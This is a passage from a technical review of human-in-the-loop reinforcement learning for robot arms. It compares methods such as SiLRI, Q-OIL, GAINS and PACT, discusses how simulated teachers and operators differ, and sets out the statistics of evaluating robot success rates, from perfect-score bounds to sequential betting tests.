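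The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task, and the same person operated every method within a task. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. After an hour of training on the knot task, SiLRI succeeded every time, while HIL-SERL's policy failed all 15 final test attempts. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres and the gripper could rotate freely, which gave the robot far more to explore than in most earlier tests of HIL-SERL.

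An experiment on closing a rubbish bin supports the explanation. With the imitation weight fixed at 0.5, the policy learned about as fast as SiLRI at first but got worse as more poor corrections arrived. Without any imitation, it eventually did about as well as SiLRI but took roughly 13 minutes longer. Copying the operator therefore saved time early on, but the policy had to be able to stop copying.

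SiLRI assumes that consistent movements are good. This handles random errors but not systematic ones. An operator who always approaches the hook from an awkward angle is consistent, so SiLRI would hold the policy close to that angle. Two operators with different but equally good techniques look inconsistent, so the policy would get less guidance from them than it could use.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the operators' instructions, because they found that stepping in at every small mistake made policies rely too much on help. Operators were to complete the first three to five attempts for the robot, then let it run out of time when it went badly off course. If it went wrong twice in the same place, they were to step in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, they were to demonstrate the whole task again. Operators could not follow these rules strictly, but the rules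 made the amount of help more comparable across methods.

### Two critics for one correction

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections mainly as suggestions about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for each step the operator controls, so the policy becomes more likely to try similar actions. If those actions don't lead to success, the task reward eventually outweighs the bonus.

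With an ordinary critic, the bonus would teach the robot to get stuck. Suppose an operator controls 20 steps, each with a bonus of 0.025, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the policy has learned to follow the operator through those steps, the bonuses add about 0.46 to the value of the state where the takeover began. The faulty step just before the takeover gains about 0.45 because it led to those bonuses, and that is nearly half the reward for completing the task.

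Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The *task critic* $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the task reward. The *optimistic critic* $Q_{\text{opt}}$ guides the policy, and training moves it towards

$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $b$ is the bonus, which is zero when the robot is in control. The estimate for the next state $s'$, with the policy's action $a'$, comes from the task critic, which contains no bonuses. Each corrected step therefore gains only its own 0.025, and the faulty step before the takeover gains nothing directly. As the operator steps in less often, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of the data and the two critics converge.

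In simulation, this method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew. Q-OIL also includes a weak imitation term, which made learning faster and steadier on a longer task.

Four people then compared six methods in 48 runs on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, and HIL-SERL failed to learn either task in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. On a real arm, one operator trained policies to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

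The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that need both arms. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections.

| Task | Success, comparison method | Success, Q-OIL | Time under human control, comparison method → Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% → 18.1% |
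| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% → 10.7% |

The coffee figures come from only ten test attempts per method. Q-OIL's advantage also depends on the quality of the corrections, and was largest when the simulated operator was weak. Most methods, including HG-DAgger, learned well from a simulated operator that always succeeded. Q-OIL relies on operators steering towards places worth exploring, even if their movements are clumsy. If the operator repeatedly leads the robot into a dead end, the bonus slows learning until the task reward corrects it.

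### When people step in at different moments

The same person may not step in at the same moment twice. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 13% differing by more than 3.3 seconds, or 33 decisions for a robot that makes ten a second.

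The GAINS method gives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the last step before a takeover. Because the timing of takeovers varies, the same action sometimes precedes a penalty and sometimes doesn't. An ordinary critic reduces these outcomes to one average, but GAINS learns the whole range. It then samples several possible actions from the policy and picks the one with the best average over its less favourable outcomes.

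Suppose a careful action always leads to a total of 5, while a bold one leads to 9 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%. The bold action has the higher average, 6. But it averages only 3 over the worse half of its outcomes, so GAINS picks the careful action.

In simulation, GAINS reached 94% success at arranging boxes. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 44% improvement over RLIF, another method that penalises takeovers. Choosing actions at random from the policy, without this caution, lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. But too much caution slowed learning, because the robot avoided actions that might have succeeded.

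People chose when to intervene in these simulations, but trained policies supplied the corrections. GAINS itself had trained the policies for the two hardest tasks, including the boxes, so the corrections may have suited it particularly well. Those were also the tasks where it beat its rivals most clearly. On a real arm, with people making the corrections, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB stick.

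GAINS makes the policy more careful when timing is inconsistent, but it does not identify which step went wrong. Its critic can pass the penalty back from the last step to earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.97, an action nine steps earlier can receive about 76% of the penalty, but so can a harmless action that came before the mistake. If an operator is always late by the same amount, the range of outcomes also does not show the delay.

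### Asking operators how late they were

A simpler approach is to ask the operators to rate their takeovers. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervise a simulated car and afterwards grade each takeover from 1 to 4. A grade of 1 means the car had made only a minor mistake, 2 that it would crash within ten steps, 3 that it needed help immediately, and 4 that the help came too late. The method uses imitation learning, not reinforcement learning.

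The grades make stretches of driving comparable. If one stretch led to a takeover at grade 3, and an operator who would have stepped in at grade 2 let another continue, the first was probably worse. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn many such comparisons into a cost for each step. A step that appears mainly in bad stretches gets a high cost, and one that appears equally often in good stretches does not. The policy then learns to copy the operator's actions and avoid high-cost steps.

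Zhu and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger and with Spencer and colleagues' earlier method, which does not use the grades. The table shows how often each policy's drive ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Driving task | HG-DAgger | Spencer and colleagues' method | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36.2% | 29.9% | 23.6% |
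| Left turn at an intersection | 44.9% | 43.8% | 39.9% |

The improvement was largest on the motorway, where people had intervened more than 2,200 times. Part of the improvement came from extra drives without supervision, in which the system graded crashes automatically. Without those drives, the rate was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's. At the intersection, the new method completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger.

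The method depends on people judging their own lateness fairly well. When the researchers replaced the operators' grades on the motorway with the level of alertness they had asked for, the rate rose from 34% to 58%. A distracted person may not know how late they were, though watching a recording afterwards could help.

A separate test isolated the effect of delay by having a program supervise a simulated humanoid and step in after a short, average or long delay. HG-DAgger learned from equal amounts of each kind of data, and the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections show how to recover from serious trouble but rarely show how to avoid it.

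### Taking credit away from the steps before a takeover

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that identifies faulty steps directly. PACT first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. It then examines successful attempts in which the operator stepped in. If estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT treats that as the start of a faulty stretch. The stretch ends when estimated progress starts to rise steadily again, or at the takeover.

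PACT then compares the operator's first action with the action the policy would have taken in the same state:

$$A=\max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\big)$$

If the critic already rates the operator's action higher, $A$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, PACT lowers the critic's targets for the faulty stretch. The reduction at step $t$ is

$$A\,e^{-3(t_r-t)/(t_r-t_a)}$$

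where $t_a$ and $t_r$ are the first and last steps of the stretch. With $A=0.2$, the last step loses 0.20, a step halfway through loses about 0.04 and the first step loses 0.01. Early steps lose less because they may have been harmless exploration. PACT also moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own.

The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks on a real arm.

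| Task | Success, HIL-SERL → PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL → PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster's handle | 85.0% → 95.0% | 43.6% → 19.1% |
| Inserting a block | 73.0% → 90.0% | 45.3% → 32.5% |
| Picking up a toy banana | 67.0% → 95.0% | 35.8% → 26.1% |
| Moving an aubergine to a plate | 55.0% → 70.0% | 54.9% → 36.6% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10.0% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% |

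Average training time also fell, from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. On the block task, success after half an hour was 90% with the full method and 60% without the changes to the critic. This supports the claim that misplaced credit was slowing HIL-SERL down, though HIL-SERL was the only competing method tested.

It is less clear that PACT's critic is more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared both methods' estimates for the faulty stretches with the rewards that followed. On average, HIL-SERL's estimates exceeded those rewards by 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task, and PACT's fell short by 0.042 to 0.152. The gap was larger for PACT on four of the five tasks. But the rewards include the operator's rescue. If the robot would have failed alone, the correct value for its own policy is lower than these rewards, so PACT's low estimates may be more accurate than they appear.

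PACT assumes that the operator's first action is better than the robot's. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, only 52 to 70% of corrections were better than the robot's action, although that figure covers more than first actions. The behavior of people operating humanoid robots in *ROVE* suggests that the first moments of a takeover may also be the worst to learn from. The progress model can fail too, for example when a task requires the robot to move backwards before it can continue.

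*ROVE* deals with those first moments by dividing each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It places a large penalty at the end of the adjustment so that the later success does not raise the estimated value of the operator's fumbling or the robot's mistakes. The critic also gives more weight to better outcomes, so it estimates what a good recovery could achieve rather than what an average one does. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster.

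Success on the whiteboard was 50% when the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and 65% when they didn't, with other settings equal. Each figure comes from 20 test attempts, so the difference is three successes and could easily be chance. The method also requires someone or something to decide when the operator has finished adjusting.

### How much operators differ

Most of these results come from very few people. Eight people took part in the main study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four in their comparison of methods and one in their tests on the real Franka arm. Zhang and colleagues measured the timing of two people. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people supervised the car.

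All eight participants tended to step in when progress stalled, and each participant's corrections were worse than their demonstrations. But they all had experience with remote control, so the study does not show how a new factory worker would behave.

Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled and an unskilled operator at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, SiLRI's success rate stayed at around 74% across the two operators' runs. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end of the hour, with a lower confidence limit of 40%. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes the operator's skill matter less. But each operator trained each method only once, so the difference between the two runs could also reflect chance variation in training.

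Two operators are too few to measure how much operators vary. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its spread runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the measured value with two people, and from about 0.66 to 2 times with eight. The phone-packing test in an earlier section shows that differences between operators can be large. The experiments here don't show how much of such a difference remains in the trained policy.

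It is also unclear what happens when several operators train the same robot. Their random mistakes might partly cancel out, but operators with different sound techniques might also give the policy contradictory corrections. Testing this would require many people to correct copies of the same starting policy several times each, both alone and in mixed groups. The solo runs would take 48 hours of robot time if eight people each did three one-hour runs with each of two methods.

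## Whether results from simulated people and laboratory tests carry over

Few research groups can spend 48 hours of robot time and eight operators on a single question. Many instead test new methods on simulated teachers, programs that stand in for human operators or raters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their own authors.

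### What a simulated teacher assumes

Testing two algorithms with six kinds of teacher on four tasks, with ten repeats of each combination, takes 480 training runs. If each run needs 1,000 comparisons at four seconds each, a person would spend about 530 hours on them, while a program answers immediately. A program also behaves the same way with every algorithm, whereas a person may tire or improve with practice between the first and the last.

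Simulation also makes results easier to score. A simulated teacher answers according to a reward that the researchers wrote, so they can measure the trained policy against the same reward. They can't do this with a real person, because nobody knows exactly what reward that person has in mind.

Researchers who use a program to simulate human feedback have to assume that people want what the program's reward measures and notice everything it counts. People mistook a robot hand in front of the camera for one that was grasping the object, but a program that reads the simulator's exact state would not have made that error. Researchers also have to assume that people's mistakes follow the rule the program uses to simulate them.

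### Six teachers with at most one fault each

Early experiments mostly used a teacher that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark with several imperfect ones. Their teachers compare two clips of $H$ steps, and the probability of preferring clip 1 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\Big(k\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r_t^{1}-r_t^{2}\big)\Big)$$

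Here $r_t^1$ and $r_t^2$ are the true rewards at step $t$ of each clip, $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $k$ measures how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later steps count for more. The perfect teacher has infinite $k$ and $\gamma=1$, and each other teacher differs from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
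| Noisy ($k=1$) | Usually picks the better clip, but less reliably when the two are close |
| Short-sighted ($\gamma=0.9$) | Judges a clip mainly by its ending |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Tying | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The short-sighted teacher is quite extreme, giving the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight. The noisy teacher's error rate depends on the units of the reward. It picks the better of two clips 52% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.1, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 5. The same setting can therefore represent a nearly random rater in one task and a nearly perfect one in another.

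Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both algorithms learned fairly well from simulated teachers that judged perfectly, skipped some comparisons or declared ties, but often learned poorly from teachers that were noisy or made mistakes. With a four-legged robot, a teacher that skipped comparisons or declared ties was even more useful than the perfect one, which has to pick a winner however small the difference.

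These results show that an algorithm's score with a perfect teacher can be a poor predictor of its score with an imperfect one, but not which imperfect teacher resembles a real person. The mistaken teacher's errors are random and the short-sighted teacher's are systematic, but all six teachers answer according to the written reward. None simulates a person who wants something else, changes their mind or misses part of the scene. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may not match any single fault and suggest combining several.

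### Ten labels from a program or from people

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a program's labels with human ones. Its method, VOTP, needs only ten labelled comparisons between clips per task in simulation. A pretrained video model turns each clip into a list of numbers that describes what happens in it, and VOTP matches thousands of unlabelled clips with the labelled clips they resemble. If one new clip resembles the winner of a labelled pair and another resembles the loser, VOTP marks the first as better. A reward model learns from all these labels, and a policy then learns from a fixed set of recordings without further practice.

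The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project. For the arm tasks, Luu and colleagues asked four people from outside robotics to provide the labels. They also trained policies on the same recordings with every reward set to zero, which shows how well a policy performs without any information about what people want.

| Task | Program's labels | Human labels | Reward of zero |
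|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walking robot, recordings of a partly trained policy | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walking robot, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
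| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The first three rows use a scale on which 100 is an expert's score, and the other tasks show success rates in percent.

Average scores with the program's labels and with human labels are close, and the walking robot accounts for the entire difference. On the other five tasks, human labels did slightly better on average. When half the recordings came from an expert, the walking robot scored 17 points lower with human labels than with the program's, and lower than with a reward of zero. Scores from five training runs typically varied by 2 points with the program's labels and 7 with the human ones, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation. But with only ten labels, a few unusual choices could have caused the drop. Another possible cause is that the written reward counts energy use, which a viewer cannot see, although this is equally true of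 the hopping robot.

Similar scores on the other tasks are weaker evidence than they appear. In the sweeping task, the policy scores only about ten points higher with either kind of label than with a reward of zero, so even poor labels could not have lowered the score by much. The hopping robot is a more informative test because good labels roughly double its score.

The comparison also omits a case where human labels worked better. For another set of hopping-robot recordings, none of the methods worked with the program's labels, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels in their main experiments. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people taught a four-legged robot better than their program did. Testing with a simulated teacher can therefore make a method look worse as well as better.

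### When people choose their own rating scale

Kharyal and colleagues studied ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and ranks the clips by predicted reward. Training then reduces the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. In the simulated version of the experiment, a program divided the range of true rewards into bands, gave every clip in a band the same rating, and supplied the same number of clips for each rating.

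Eight people then rated clips of a reaching arm, a hopping robot or both, giving 100 ratings per task. They chose how many classes to use and used between 4 and 12. Some classes contained only one clip. People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, whereas the program gave every clip within a band the same rating.

This behaviour violates an assumption behind R4's mathematical guarantee. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with ideal ratings, their method accepts exactly those rewards that put the rated clips in the right order. The proof assumes that each rater has a fixed personal reward and uses each class for its own range of that reward, without errors. The ratings alone don't show whether the participants had personal rewards that differed from the written one or were inconsistent.

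R4 still did better than an older rating method on both tasks with human ratings, as it had with simulated ratings on other tasks. Its results were only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Simulation therefore correctly predicted which method would do better, even though the simulated ratings looked quite different from people's. The participants reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but 100 ratings is a short job, and the study does not show how ratings change over weeks of such work.

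### Ranking algorithms without people

If simulated teachers reliably put algorithms in the right order, researchers could use them to choose which methods to test on people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this for robot operators. Four people had supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, once per combination. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models of when an operator steps in:

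- The progress-based model usually steps in when the robot has made too little progress over a recent window of steps.
- The action-based model steps in when the robot's latest action looks poor.
- The random model steps in as often as real people did, but at arbitrary moments.

All three used the same kind of corrections, which came from a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50 to 70% of the time. For each model, the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success and compared the order with the one from real operators, using Spearman's rank correlation:

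$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms and $d_i$ is the difference between algorithm $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. The progress-based model matched the human order exactly, but the other two did not. HIL-SERL looked better with random interventions, and the action-based model favoured HG-DAgger.

A random guess would match the order of six algorithms one time in 720, or 0.14% of the time, but some parts of the order were easy to predict. Three of the algorithms are closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, and a method identical to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn within the time allowed. If any reasonable model would get the order right except within three pairs of neighbouring algorithms, only eight orders remain, and a random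 guess among them would match one time in eight.

The human ranking is uncertain because four other people might have produced a different one. Swapping two adjacent algorithms lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so a difference that small may be due to chance. The correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between algorithms, and a model can rank them correctly while greatly overstating how often each succeeds.

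The researchers chose the progress-based model's window and threshold to predict takeovers by eight people in their earlier study, which used the same interface and the same family of simulated tasks. They did not tune the model on the rankings, so the match is not circular, but it shows only that the model works in conditions much like those it came from. The eight people also stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they did so because the researchers told them to, operators without that instruction may behave differently.

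Even so, the experiment is a good reason to prefer the progress-based model to the other two for early tests. In a stronger test, researchers would fix the model's settings and publish its predicted ranking of a new set of algorithms before another laboratory trained those algorithms with its own operators.

### One method in six sets of tests

Results from real robots and real operators may not carry over either. HIL-SERL is a common baseline, so several teams have trained it on their own tasks, and two of them report the newest figures.

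*Res-HIL* keeps a policy trained by imitation fixed and learns only a correction to add to each of that policy's actions. When the operator takes over, it trains the correction to match the difference between the operator's action and the fixed policy's. It also subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards for the last three steps before a takeover, counting back from the latest. After at most 45 minutes of training, the method succeeded in 88 to 100% of attempts on five tasks.

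*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different team than HIL-SERL. It learns how valuable a state is from successful human examples, and uses this to keep the critic from undervaluing the actions people took there. It also learns a region of actions similar to the operators' own. Training lets the policy follow its critic freely within this region and pushes it back when it leaves. The final policies succeeded in 92 to 100% of attempts.

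HIL-SERL did far worse in both comparisons than its developers had reported. The table lists these results alongside four earlier ones. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Tested by | Tasks | Training time for HIL-SERL | Operators | Test attempts per task | Success of HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's developers | Memory card, drive, cable clip, dashboard, timing belt and others | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 for the belt | – | 100 | 100% |
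| AutoSERL's developers | USB stick, plug, three objects to hang up, drawer | 6 to 70 minutes | – | 50 | 100%, where training stopped |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rubbish bin, T-shaped block, Chinese knot, spoon | 60 minutes on the knot | One person per task | 15 | 93%, 27%, 0%, 47% |
| Liu and colleagues | Toaster, block, toy banana, aubergine, pegs | 23 to 143 minutes | – | – | 85%, 73%, 67%, 55%, 10% (average 58.0%) |
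| *Res-HIL* | Easy peg, hard peg, vent lid, cable with two cameras, cable with three | 20 minutes on the easy peg, 45 on the others | Number not given | 50 after each of three training runs | 100%, 94%, 84%, 0%, 0% |
| Luo and colleagues | T-shaped block, bottle cap, gear, plug, two cables | – | Number not given | 60 | 17%, 2%, 7%, 0%, 0% |

Tasks with the same name can differ greatly. HIL-SERL took 8 minutes to learn to insert a plug in the AutoSERL comparison but never succeeded in the ReF-HIL one. The robot in the AutoSERL comparison already held the plug and began every attempt from the same position, while the one in the ReF-HIL comparison began from varying positions and had to pick the plug up from a table first. With a reward only at the end, the ReF-HIL task gives the robot much less to learn from. The T-shaped block tasks are a closer match, and their results are similar, with 4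 successes in 15 attempts for Zhao and colleagues and 10 in 60 for Luo and colleagues.

Results also depend on training time. On the hard peg in *Res-HIL*, HIL-SERL's success was 30% after ten minutes and 94% after 45, so a comparison that stopped early would have made it look far worse. The same training time can also give different numbers of steps. The robots in that study took seven steps a second and those in the ReF-HIL study took ten, so an hour of uninterrupted practice gives 25,200 steps in the first and 36,000 in the second. Teegavarapu and colleagues generally stopped after 10,000 steps on a real arm, while HIL-SERL's developers trained the memory card task for an hour and a half at ten steps a second, which allows up to 54,000.

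Laboratories also count success differently. In the vent task, the robot must insert one edge of a lid before the other. HIL-SERL's policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. Counting those attempts as successes raises its score from 84% to 100%. When Zhao and colleagues plotted success during training, they counted only attempts the robot completed alone. They say earlier work also counted attempts in which a person had helped.

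Even the ranking of methods can reverse from one set of tests to another. HIL-SERL easily beat HG-DAgger in tests by its developers. But in the ReF-HIL comparison, HG-DAgger succeeded in 87% of attempts with the T-shaped block and 77% with the bottle cap, compared with 17% and 2% for HIL-SERL. Zhao and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's fast early learning in their own tests to their larger workspace, which gives reinforcement learning more to explore. In earlier work, objects typically moved by less than 10 centimetres.

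Other methods also do worse outside their original tests. SiLRI had a perfect score on the Chinese knot, but in the ReF-HIL comparison it succeeded in 55% of attempts with the T-shaped block, 37% with the bottle cap, 10% with the gear and none with the plug or the cables. Luo and colleagues used the published code for all the rival methods and adapted it to their robot. A team usually knows its own method best, so some of the gap may come from better tuning of that method. Every comparison in the table except the first comes from a team presenting a rival method.

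Success also depends on how well each part of a method suits the task. Without its region of permitted actions, ReF-HIL's success rate fell by 18 percentage points on the cables but rose from 95% to 100% on the gear. Because success rates depend on the task, the operator and the set-up, a result from one laboratory is a poor guide to results in another unless all three are similar. The table therefore doesn't show that HIL-SERL's original results were wrong, and averaging its six rows wouldn't give the method's true success rate.

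### Weaknesses that recur in the experiments

Some of this variation is unavoidable, but better experiments would show where it comes from. In many studies a single person supervises every method, which makes the comparison fairer but ties the result to that person's habits. The order of the runs can also matter, because an operator who trains the new method last has had more practice by then, so researchers should vary the order.

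Operators may also favour a method without meaning to. If the person who designed a method that penalises the steps before a takeover also operates the robot, they know when a takeover would be most useful and may wait longer to help a rival method. Neither *Res-HIL* nor Luo and colleagues say whether the operators were authors, or describe any attempt to hide from them which method was running. A colleague could start each run under a code name, though an experienced operator might still recognise a method from how the robot moves.

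Repeated tests can give a false impression of precision. The margins of error that Luo and colleagues report come from three batches of 20 attempts, not from separate training runs, so they don't show how a second run with the same operator would have turned out. *Res-HIL* repeated the training three times, and success rates at any given point differed by at most four percentage points. This is good evidence that the results are repeatable within one laboratory, but it doesn't show how another operator would have done.

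Tests often use few starting positions. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested peg insertion from 10 fixed positions, and AutoSERL's main comparison used one. A policy that works from the tested positions may still fail from a position between or beyond them.

Researchers also usually test a policy on the robot it trained on, in the same room, with the same cameras and lighting. Zhao and colleagues made their test harder by moving objects during an attempt. Three policies had done almost equally well in the ordinary test, but when the researchers moved the rubbish bin as the gripper approached its lid, HG-DAgger's success fell from 93% to 7%, HIL-SERL's from 93% to 33% and SiLRI's from 100% to 93%.

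## What testing would justify trust when conditions change

Moving the rubbish bin during an attempt worsened two policies' performance so much that a few attempts were enough to reveal the drop. Smaller weaknesses take far more attempts to find, and even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability $R$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then succeeds in all of $n$ trials with probability $R^n$. To find what a perfect score proves with 95% confidence, look for the success rate at which such a score would be a 5% fluke:

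$$R^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad R=0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 trials this gives 0.942, so AutoSERL's 50 successes in 50 attempts show only that its success rate is above about 94%. A policy that fails one time in 17 would still succeed in all 50 trials in about one test out of 20.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of trials needed, without a single failure, to show a success rate $R$ with confidence $C$:

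$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For $C=0.95$ and $R=0.999$, this is $-2.9957/-0.0010005$, or 2,995 trials after rounding up.

| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure | Time at 30 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 59 | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 250 hours |

Each extra nine costs ten times as many trials. A single failure raises the requirement for 99.9% from 2,995 trials to about 4,740.

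Published bounds can differ because researchers use different conventions. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2%, while the formula above gives 86.1%. The first figure comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two directions.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many robotics papers report. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials per condition. With 20 trials per policy, a gap of 18 points still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored lower is the better one. Many of the differences between methods in earlier sections are 18 points or less.

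All these figures assume independent trials, but robot trials often share an operator, a table set-up or a long uninterrupted run. If 50 trials come from five sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula used earlier for groups of raters they are equivalent to about 26 independent trials. A perfect score then shows only that the success rate is at least about 89%.

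### Tests that may stop early

Robot trials are slow, so researchers like to check the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. This is a mistake with an ordinary statistical test, because a 5% false-alarm rate holds only if researchers run the test once. If they run it after each of five equal batches and stop at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%.

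*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that allows researchers to check the results repeatedly as trials come in. The researcher sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the researcher uses the test to decide whether to declare a winner or run another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, neither policy is declared the winner. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

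A later method, N-SCORE, is easier to follow because it works like a bet. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet that the new policy is better than the old one. After the $n$th pair of trials, the capital becomes

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big(1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi_{n-1}$ is the stake, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the bet is fair or unfavourable and the capital does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher looks. A capital of 20 is therefore enough to declare the new policy better with a 5% error rate.

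Suppose the stake is always half the capital. The capital grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss take it to 25.6 and end the test. If the old policy succeeds half the time and the new one 90% of the time, the test typically needs about 20 pairs. If the policies are nearly equal, it needs hundreds, because a few trials aren't enough to tell them apart.

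N-SCORE can also use partial-credit scores. A policy that completes 90% of a task every time and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but partial scores distinguish them quickly. On recorded data from over 4,500 real trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test.

Comparing more than two policies again creates repeated chances of a false result. Six policies form 15 pairs, so to keep the overall error rate at 5%, the simplest correction allows each comparison only 0.33%, which slows them all. *AnyRank* (2026) speeds up the process by transferring the error allowance from settled comparisons to those still open. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, apply betting to the average score of a single policy and use simulator predictions to reduce the number of physical trials needed, though their demonstrations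 use synthetic data.

### Harms too rare to test for

Early stopping helps little when failures are very rare, because the test must still run long enough to have a fair chance of detecting one. The best-known example is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the formula for a perfect score to driverless cars, counting miles instead of trials. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

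That figure assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

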